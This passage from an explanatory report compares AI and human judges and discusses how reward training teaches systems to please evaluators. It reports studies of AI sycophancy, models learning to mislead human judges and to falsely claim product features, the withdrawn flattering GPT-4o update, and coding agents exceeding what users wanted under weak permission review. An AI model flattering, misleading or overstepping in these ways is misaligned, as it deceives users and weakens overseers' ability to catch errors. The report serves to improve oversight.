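Separate copies of the model rate the archive's pictures from 1 to 5, and the 100 pictures that the model sees in later sessions include top-rated ones. Earle and colleagues ran each version six times, with 2,000 sessions per run. In some versions, every session began with one of up to 1,000 personalities written by another model, such as one with a fondness for images that suggest campfire smoke.

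To measure variety, the researchers used a network that places similar pictures close together. They picked 100 pictures that were as far apart as possible, then found the largest distance from any picture in the archive to the nearest of those 100. This distance is the visual coverage, and a larger value means a more varied archive. Semantic coverage is the same measurement for one-sentence captions of the pictures.

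| Who chose the pictures | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Model with 1,000 personalities | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Model with 10 personalities | 0.605 | 0.698 |
| Model without personalities | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Random choice | 0.612 | 0.692 |

Without personalities, the model produced an archive hardly more varied than random choice did, though its pictures looked more like real objects. With 1,000 personalities, the model closed about three-quarters of the gap in visual coverage between random choice and people, and its semantic coverage was about equal to people's.

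Using ten personalities didn't help, apparently because each kept returning to its own part of the archive. One looking for the red of terracotta published many nearly identical red squares. With 1,000 personalities, the 100 pictures offered to a session rarely include its own favourites, so it has to continue from something else.

### What the coverage scores miss

People took larger steps between published pictures than the model did. In one human line of descent, a face led to an eye, then a frog, then a car. The model reached a similar car through a bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament. This is only one pair of examples, but Earle and colleagues saw the same tendency across the archives, and also found the human pictures sharper and more evocative.

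When the model could remember its last ten steps, several archives filled with almost photographic pictures of drink-can lids. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, the project's website, shows the top-rated list from one of these runs, and every picture on it is a can lid with a perfect score of 5. The model's ratings did not reveal this problem, but visual coverage did, falling to 0.512, well below the score for random choice.

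The opposite problem appeared with 1,000 personalities. Busy, mostly grey patterns that people find meaningless made up 10–20% of those archives, and they may have raised the semantic coverage. Gemini 2.5 Pro both chose the pictures and wrote the captions, so it may have described each pattern as something different. Its tie with people on semantic coverage is therefore weak evidence that it explored as well as they did.

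The comparison was also uneven. The researchers instructed the model to evolve pictures of familiar objects, while Picbreeder's users could evolve whatever they liked. The researchers also had to set a fixed session length, because the model otherwise published one minor variation after another.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is a 2025 model, far behind current ones, so a newer model might do better. But a designer should test this, because Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and often fixated on mushroom shapes.

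The model costs roughly a quarter as much as a paid worker. A run of about 10,000 sessions in which the model kept each whole session in memory cost around $10,000, or $1 a session. A person would take about 15 minutes to go through a session's 300 pictures, which costs $3.75 at $15 an hour. Giving the model a shorter memory reduces its cost further. The model also doesn't get tired.

### Scoring candidates against a checklist

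When a designer can describe the goal in words, which was not possible in Picbreeder, a model can check candidates against the description. *Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model splits a request into yes-or-no requirements, such as whether a chart has a title. A second model writes four candidate solutions, and a third judges which requirements each one meets. The share of requirements met replaces the fitness function. The higher-scoring half become parents, and the second model revises them using the judge's comments.

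On a set of 55 software projects, three rounds of this raised the share of requirements met from 48.5% to 61.9%, but the number of projects completed fell from two to one (3.64% to 1.82%). A difference of one project could easily be chance, but the scoring rule encourages this result because a program that meets nine out of ten requirements scores 90%, even if the missing one makes it useless.

The system also improved on the other three benchmarks. But on two of them, the same judge guided the search and gave the final scores, so those gains may partly reflect solutions that suited that judge. The judge gave consistent scores when it marked the same charts repeatedly, but that doesn't rule out a steady bias.

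The judge's written comments were an advantage over a person's clicks. When the second model received only the scores, the average mark for charts fell from 59.9 to 54.3 out of 100.

### Different choices, similar creatures

*An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation* (Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026) directly compares a model's choices with people's in the evolution of virtual creatures made of soft and rigid blocks. The judge saw snapshots of two creatures in motion and chose the one that moved more "adorably", "weirdly" or "solemnly". The program asked the model about each pair twice, swapping the positions the second time, and accepted its choice only if it picked the same creature both times. This is a sensible precaution with any model judge, since some favour whichever option comes first.

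Nine students then judged the same starting pairs, 90 for each word. They made the same choice as the model 43% of the time for "adorably", 62% for "weirdly" and 56% for "solemnly". With 90 pairs, coin tosses would usually agree with the model between 40% and 60% of the time. Only the result for "weirdly" was outside that range, but agreement varied from 43% to 77% among the three students who judged that word.

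After 20 generations, the students' creatures resembled the model's. In both groups, the weird ones spread their bodies wide, and the solemn ones were nearly square and barely moved. However, the students preferred solid squares, while the model often produced hollow ones. By the end, the students reported more fatigue and less concentration.

A search can combine many unreliable choices into a clear trend, whether they come from a model or a careless user. Suppose half the creatures have an inherited trait that people find weird, and when only one creature in a pair has it, the model picks that creature 62% of the time. After ten generations, 93% of the creatures will have the trait. But if a program used the same choices as labels, 38% of them would be wrong.

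The study was small, and the resemblance between the creatures is mostly the researchers' impression. The model was a compressed version of Gemma 3 12B, a small model from 2025. The researchers also didn't measure how often two students agreed with each other, so some of their disagreement with the model may be ordinary differences in taste.

### Models and crowd workers as labellers

The best models now label text more accurately than most people a researcher could hire. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* also tested models on its task, which was to decide whether "they" referred to a group, to anyone in general or to one particular person.

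| Who labelled | Correct |
|---|---|
| Best single person | 95.7% |
| Best model, Kimi K3 | 94.5% |
| People's most common answer | 86.2% |
| Average of the more accurate people | 78.5% |
| Average crowd worker | About 69% |

The best of the 73 people was probably both skilled and a little lucky, and nobody can hire that person without first testing the others. But the participants exposed a bad rule in the instructions, which the models didn't. A model that follows such a rule faithfully gets a high score, and the rule stays in place. The instructions defined "everyone" as plural, but many participants labelled it as general, and their comments showed that the rule conflicted with the rest of the instructions. The researcher then revised the categories.

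Accuracy in that test means agreement with one researcher's answer key. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* instead compares how well models agree with people to how well people agree with each other. Three doctoral students and 13 models labelled texts from 14 political science studies. Agreement was scored on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the seven clearer tasks, the students' agreement with each other averaged 0.61, and all but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with the students. On the other seven tasks, the students' agreement with each other was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44 with the students. Crowd workers agreed with the students less than the models did.

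The students had no training or practice round, so a well-prepared team might have outperformed the models. But the models struggled with the same texts as the students, which suggests that unclear texts and instructions caused much of the disagreement. When the researchers rewrote the instructions for one task, the students' agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also improved.

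The evidence for images is more mixed. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?* (2026) estimates that models reach 50–80% of the quality of human tags, at as little as a thousandth of the cost. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues found in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) that mistakes in the human labels, like those in ImageNet, explain some of the apparent shortfall in such tests.

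People still seem to have an advantage with unusual images. *Radio Galaxy Zoo EMU* (2025) reports that volunteers are especially good at recognising rare or ambiguous objects in radio images of the sky. Its early results, from 97,000 classifications, show that combining volunteers with AI works better than automated methods alone. A model that does well on average may therefore miss the unusual objects an astronomer hopes to find.

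### Keeping a small human sample

A designer who replaces people with a model can keep a few of them to measure its errors. Suppose a model checks 10,000 answers from a chatbot and passes 70% of them. People check a random 400 of these, and on those 400 the model's pass rate is 6 percentage points higher than theirs. The best estimate of the share that people would pass is then:

70% − 6% = 64%

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) named this method and extended it to medians and other statistics. Survey researchers had long used the basic version for averages. The estimate is right on average even if the model is poor, because the model's bias is measured on the human sample and subtracted.

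The margin of error depends mainly on how much the model and the people differ on individual answers. Count a difference of 1 when only the model passes an answer, −1 when only the people pass it, and 0 when they agree. If the model passes 45 answers that people fail, and fails 21 that people pass, the differences add up to 24. That is 6% of 400, and the standard deviation of the differences is 0.4. The 95% margin is:

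1.96 × √(0.4²/400 + 0.7 × 0.3/10,000) = 1.96 × √(0.0004 + 0.00002) = 0.04

The result is therefore 64%, give or take 4 points. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the first term, so having the model check another 10,000 answers would barely reduce it.

Without the model, the same 400 human checks would give a margin of 4.7 points, and reaching 4 points would take about 550 checks, so the model saves about 150. If the model agreed with people more often, so that the standard deviation was 0.2, the margin would shrink to 2.2 points. Matching that without the model would take about 1,900 checks.

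Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on real data, including Galaxy Zoo's. To show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 human labels with the model's help and 449 without it. Across six such problems, the method reduced the number of labels needed by between 15% and 60%. In every application they tested, treating the model's answers as correct gave an interval that missed the true value.

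*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives practical rules for using the method. People should check at least 30 items for each system under comparison, and the program should choose those items at random. The designer shouldn't use the same items to adjust the judge's instructions, because that would make the judge look more accurate than it is. If the squared correlation between the judge's answers and the people's is below 0.2, the judge isn't worth using. A value of 0.4 or more brings a useful saving, and the chatbot example is at that level. Arawjo's version of the method also gives a weak judge less weight, which would make the 400 checks in the example worth about 650.

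Arawjo found that the correction is needed even when the judge agrees closely with people. If a judge slightly favours long answers, and one of two equally good chatbots writes longer ones, even that chatbot's tiny advantage looks statistically significant over thousands of answers. In one set of simulations, a biased judge had a chance-adjusted agreement of 0.81 with people, which researchers conventionally call "almost perfect". About 37% of tests on its uncorrected scores still showed a difference that didn't exist, instead of the intended 5%.

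The correction fixes the overall rate but not the individual labels. In the chatbot example, the model and the people disagree on 66 of the 400 answers, so they would probably disagree on about 1,650 of the 10,000, and nobody knows which ones. That's acceptable for a report on the chatbot's quality. But if the program sends customers every answer that the model passes, they still receive the ones it passed by mistake. Any mistake that all the human checkers make also remains in the corrected rate.

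The designer can look for individual errors by having people review items on which several models disagree, as *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* recommends. Those items are harder than average, so the program shouldn't mix them into the random sample.

### When the person's preference is the answer

Replacing the human judge with an AI model is most justified when the right answer doesn't depend on who gives it and the designer can check some of the answers independently. For example, a model could judge whether a chart has a title. A model can also guide a search towards a goal that someone has described, if people look at the results before using them.

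A model can't replace the person when the answer is a fact about that person. A crime witness is useful because they saw the culprit, which the model didn't. A potter who wants a vase for their own kitchen can't be wrong about which one they like, so a model that chooses a different vase has predicted their preference wrongly. If a model had replaced the listeners in DarwinTunes, the experiment would have shown what music the model selects instead of what people select.

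Questions about what a group thinks are harder to recognise, because they can look like ordinary labelling. Suppose 60% of people find a joke offensive and 40% don't. A model that always answers "offensive" matches the majority, but a survey based on its answers would report that 100% of people find the joke offensive. A human sample would correct this to 60%, but the model would have saved no work, because an answer that never varies carries no information about who disagrees.

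Real models show a milder form of this problem. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between labellers, warns that language models' judgements span a narrower range than people's do. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) therefore proposes sampling people from across the range of viewpoints and estimating each group's answer separately, using the model's labels only as an aid. This takes more human answers than a single overall estimate, because each group needs its own sample.

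Many tasks contain both kinds of question, and the designer can split the questions between the model and the human. For example, a model could discard the vases that would tip over or couldn't hold a flower, and the potter could choose among the rest.

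## When the system learns to please its judges

People can only reward what they can see. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot being trained by the method of Christiano and colleagues to grasp an object. People compared video clips of its attempts, and the robot learned to hold its hand in the camera's line of sight to the object, which looked like a grasp on video even though the hand held nothing. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the judges estimate depth.

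The robot learned to fool people without anyone programming it to. If a movement happens to look like a grasp, people prefer that clip, and training makes the movement more common. Any search that selects for human approval keeps whatever raises it, including results that only look good.

### Selecting harder

Suppose a language model writes many answers to a question. Their true quality averages 50 points. Each answer also gains or loses points for presentation, such as confident wording, and these average zero. Quality and presentation vary independently along bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 10. The judge can't tell them apart and scores their sum. If the program keeps only the answer with the highest score, the average results are:

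| Answers to choose from | Judge's score | True quality | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 58 | 54 | 4 |
| 100 | 85 | 68 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 104 | 77 | 27 |

The search is still worth running here, because quality rises too. But the judge's score overstates quality by 4 points when the search covers two answers and by 27 when it covers 10,000. A judge who could score quality alone would have found an answer with a quality of about 89.

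The result is worse when the answers hardly differ in quality. If the standard deviation of quality is 2 instead of 10, the winner among 10,000 gains 38 points of presentation and only 1.5 of quality. Quality can fall if the more attractive answers tend to be worse, for example because the truth is disappointing. If presentation varies twice as much as quality and has a correlation of −0.6 with it, the winner scores 62 points above average but its quality is 5 points below average.

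Training a model on a reward has much the same effect as choosing from more answers. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this increases sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer 1 point higher than every correction. In their idealised version of training, a certain amount of optimisation pressure multiplies the odds of agreement by e (about 2.7), which raises agreement to 40%. Three times that pressure raises it to 83%. If the reward model favoured corrections by 1 point instead, the lower pressure would reduce agreement to 8%.

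Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each. Publicly available reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others.

### Judges who accepted more wrong answers

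In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on real judges. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then judged the models' outputs from before and after training, using 250 questions for each task. For the passages, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, with the passage and the model's argument in front of them. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

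| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, a model of people's judgements on this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, a model of people's general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

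The outputs were hardly more correct after training. In the first row, the judges were less accurate than chance. The trained model sometimes invented statistics to support a wrong answer, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often, which removed a useful warning sign. Training had rewarded programs for passing two easy tests, chosen because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Some of the trained model's faulty programs then passed every test that the student judges wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they weren't being careless.

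However, the setup made this outcome more likely. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the code had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model didn't see the passage at all. The language model therefore had little chance of becoming more accurate, but it could still become more persuasive, as in the example where answers hardly differ in quality.

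Chandna and colleagues reran the second setup, giving both models the full passages, using a newer language model and making several smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't rerun the other two setups or repeat the test with human judges. In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the original researchers say that popular training software often cuts long texts, and that they hid the passage from the reward model to imitate judges who have no time to read it. That is a reasonable basis for hiding it from the reward model, but it doesn't explain why the model that answers the questions should also lack the passage. The experiment is good evidence that people can fall for such answers, but it doesn't reliably show how often ordinary training produces them.

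A model that has the facts can still learn to misreport them if its judge can't check. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a shopping assistant that could see product details hidden from the customer. Training for customer satisfaction had these effects:

| What the assistant knew about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
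| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |

Separate questions suggested that the model could still mostly identify the facts, but that its claims no longer reflected them. Another language model simulated the satisfied customers in training, so the exact rates may not apply to training on real people's ratings.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

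OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This early assessment didn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, such as better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations.

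OpenAI's standard test results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. That trial couldn't provide much warning, because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

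The release began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates early.

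### Competing for votes

On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with a version of the Bradley–Terry model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

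Some of the benefit of entering many versions of a model is luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. With 27 identical copies and the same margin, the best score would be about 21 points too high on average.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputes the size of the effect. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and this gain shrinks as new votes arrive. LMArena also points out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, and that any company may test several versions. Singh and colleagues had simulated a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, but LMArena objects that they chose the spread of the scores arbitrarily. Singh's paper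 also gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions, so the simulation is a poor guide to the real figure. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

New votes correct for luck, but they can't show whether a version is better or just more appealing to voters. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different amounts of the site's data. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test designed to resemble the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena replies that an AI model judged that test, so the gain may not carry over to human votes. LMArena also considers it a benefit of the site that companies can find the version people prefer. That view is fair if the company wants a popular chatbot, but a buyer who needs accurate answers should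 also look at tests that check accuracy.

### What helps, and what it costs

The white lines in the robot's video were an easy remedy because they showed the judges what they had been missing. Checking a long answer takes much more work. The passages Wen and colleagues used averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which take about 16 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Paying judges to read everything would cost about five times as much as paying them for three minutes. But the benefit can be large. When Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement to 72% depended on access to the full text. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, the model became more accurate and its remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

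Using fresh judges requires extra answers and mainly corrects for lucky scores. LMArena promised to mark a company's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived if the company had tested more than ten versions at once. But new judges with the same weaknesses will approve the same misleading answers. Shapira and colleagues suggest having someone other than the user judge the answer, since a user who holds a false belief is likely to prefer an answer that agrees with it. Nobody has yet compared the two arrangements directly.

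Another remedy is to ask people for their ratings after they know how things turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one shopping assistant on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome, such as learning that a television lacked the promised resolution. An AI model gave the ratings during training, but 200 people then tested the assistants in an imaginary shop.

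| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchases that people regretted | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings would have given the designer no reason to prefer the second assistant. Real outcomes can take months to appear, and other events may affect them. A simulation avoids the wait, but it has to predict the consequences well enough, which is easier for advice about a television than for advice about a career.

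Limiting the search is easy but gives up some of its benefits. In the first example, choosing from 100 answers instead of 10,000 avoids 9.5 points of presentation but loses 9.5 points of quality. A penalty aimed at the unwanted behaviour loses less quality. In the sycophancy example, subtracting 1 point from every answer that agrees with a false belief would keep agreement at 20%, whatever the pressure. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty of this kind is the smallest correction that prevents agreement from increasing. They didn't test it, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The designer needs a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs, because the system may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

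AI assistance can help judges find errors they would otherwise miss. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models at OpenAI to point out problems in code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than paid reviewers. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated as flawless, but they sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

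These critics were also trained on human feedback, so they too may have learned to write critiques that only sound right. A designer should therefore test an assistant on code with known bugs and on code without any, and count how often people reach the correct verdict with and without its help. It is also harder to make assistance useful when the AI already judges better than the person. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), the AI rater was more accurate overall at fact-checking than a typical person. The paper tested ten forms of assistance on a subset of cases selected according to the AI's confidence, since people may still be able to help when the AI is unsure.

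## Testing whether the human reviewers catch errors

A person who approves nearly every request may be reading each one carefully or clicking without looking. If 5 requests in 1,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of all requests and someone who never reads them approves 100%, so the approval rate is a poor way to tell the two apart. The designer needs to know how many of the dangerous requests the reviewer approved.

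### What a high approval rate leaves open

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has long asked users for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Users approved 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic sees this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people asked to approve many requests stop paying attention to them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that people may also keep approving because they feel pressure to finish the work. But most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful user would approve too.

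The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, so they don't approve everything by reflex. But this doesn't prove they neglect the other prompts. People often reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach, while few have a preference about how an agent lists the files in a folder.

The 97% figure also covers only the permission prompts that appeared. In June 2026, about 48% of active users of the command-line version had rules that in practice let the agent run almost any command without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

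### One dangerous command per session

To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an AI model decides whether each action may go ahead.

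The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people refused 6 that the check allowed. The remaining numbers follow from these:

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
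| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the people and the check caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the check alone. People refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of the 116 that it missed, perhaps because the danger in the missed commands was harder to see.

The combined figure assumes that people would behave the same way if the check ran before they saw the prompts. They would see far fewer prompts, which might make them more careful, but they might also assume that the remaining prompts were safe.

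Refusals also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same.

### How far the study applies to real work

Anthropic was testing its own product, which it was about to make the default for most subscribers. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose if a command deleted something. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual or more eager to finish.

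People seem to be more careful when the work is their own. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies in which people relied too much on a machine's advice and four in which they didn't. All four used experts on tasks that matched their work, while many of the other nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result. Developers working on their own projects would probably catch more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that the testers caught, but they would need to catch more than six times as many to match the check.

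A survey by researchers with no stake in Claude Code suggests that inattention is common in real work too. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how they supervise coding agents. They found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to often approve something without close review than those who weren't (70% compared with 43%). These figures are self-reported, and people may underreport a habit that makes them look careless.

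The study also compared only how many dangerous commands each side caught, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Users are better placed to judge what they agreed to, if they read the request.

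The study is therefore good evidence that people who see a long series of harmless prompts let most of the dangerous ones through, but it isn't evidence that the check is better than a careful reviewer. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. It leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that the machine didn't flag.

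*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The experiment measures how people respond to bad advice. It does not measure how often a real system would mislead them, because almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong.

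A more recent experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller effect. 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In about 7% of cases, the experts replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one after seeing the AI's. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. The AI still improved the experts' accuracy overall.

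People can also trust a machine too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, participants followed wrong advice in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. In both samples, they rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study which found that judges in Kentucky at first adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back. A test of reviewers should therefore count the good requests they refuse as well as the bad ones they approve.

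The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra work. Approval gates also often make disagreeing harder than agreeing, because approving takes one click while refusing means explaining what is wrong or doing the job another way.

Sometimes a request doesn't contain enough information for the reviewer to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt contained too little information. For example, a request to run a program called "setup.py" looks routine, but the user can't see what the program will do, however carefully they read the prompt.

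### How attention fades

People who miss an error usually don't realise it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic tests didn't reveal. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such mistakes. In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on those where they failed, although some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code.

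An obvious failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came straight after a task whose tests had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Reviewers of real projects also become more lenient over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code by AI agents in public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments per review fell by 22% between their earliest and latest reviews. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

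The reviewers may have approved more of the agents' code with fewer comments because they were fatigued, but the code may also have improved, which would make the change reasonable. Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality. A designer can settle the question by adding errors to the code and counting how many the reviewers find.

### Running a seeded test

A seeded test places known errors among real cases. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, describe two such tests that US regulators already use. Airport screeners see images of fictitious weapons on their live X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the regulator already knows. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for the people who review AI agents' activity at the leading AI companies.

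For the online shop that is refunding customers for a recalled lamp, a test could work like this:

1. **Choose realistic errors.** Past mistakes are the best source, such as a refund of $400 instead of $40 or a list with duplicate orders. A second person confirms that each request is wrong and that a reviewer could tell from the information on the screen.
2. **Block the effects.** The program marks the request as a test behind the scenes, so that approving it does nothing. If the test replaced a real request, the program shows the real one next.
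3. **Vary the timing and workload.** The program picks random moments, including busy hours and the end of long shifts.
4. **Count the results.** The designer decides in advance whether asking a question or editing the request counts as catching the error. The count includes harmless requests that reviewers refuse, because someone who refuses everything catches every error.
5. **Tell the reviewer.** Reviewers learn soon afterwards which errors they missed and how they could have noticed them.

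If reviewers catch 45 of 50 errors, the detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 78% to 97%. They might be missing anywhere from one error in 30 to more than one in five. Catching 450 of 500 would narrow the interval to about 87% to 92%.

Small tests are even less informative about differences between conditions. If 25 of the 50 errors appear at the start of shifts and 25 at the end, and reviewers catch 24 of the early ones and 21 of the late ones, the difference could easily be due to chance.

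Tests also have to be rare enough that reviewers don't expect them. With one test in every 200 requests, 50 tests require 10,000 requests, or about four weeks' work for someone who handles 60 an hour. If only one real request in 1,000 contains an error, five out of six errors the reviewer sees are still tests. Seeing these extra errors may keep the reviewer alert, since people are more likely to notice things that appear often, but the measured catch rate then applies only while the tests continue. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate how many real errors reviewers catch.

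If reviewers miss many errors, the designer can show the same requests to other people, tell them that some are wrong and give them plenty of time. If these people find the errors, the problem is probably the original reviewers' attention or workload; otherwise, the requests probably need to show more information.

When an automated check screens the requests first, the designer should add the errors before the check. A test that adds them only to the reviewers' queue leaves out errors that would never have reached a person. Pistillo and colleagues suggest measuring the share of errors that get past both the automated monitors and the people. In Anthropic's study, 110 of the 1,053 commands (10.4%) would have got past both.

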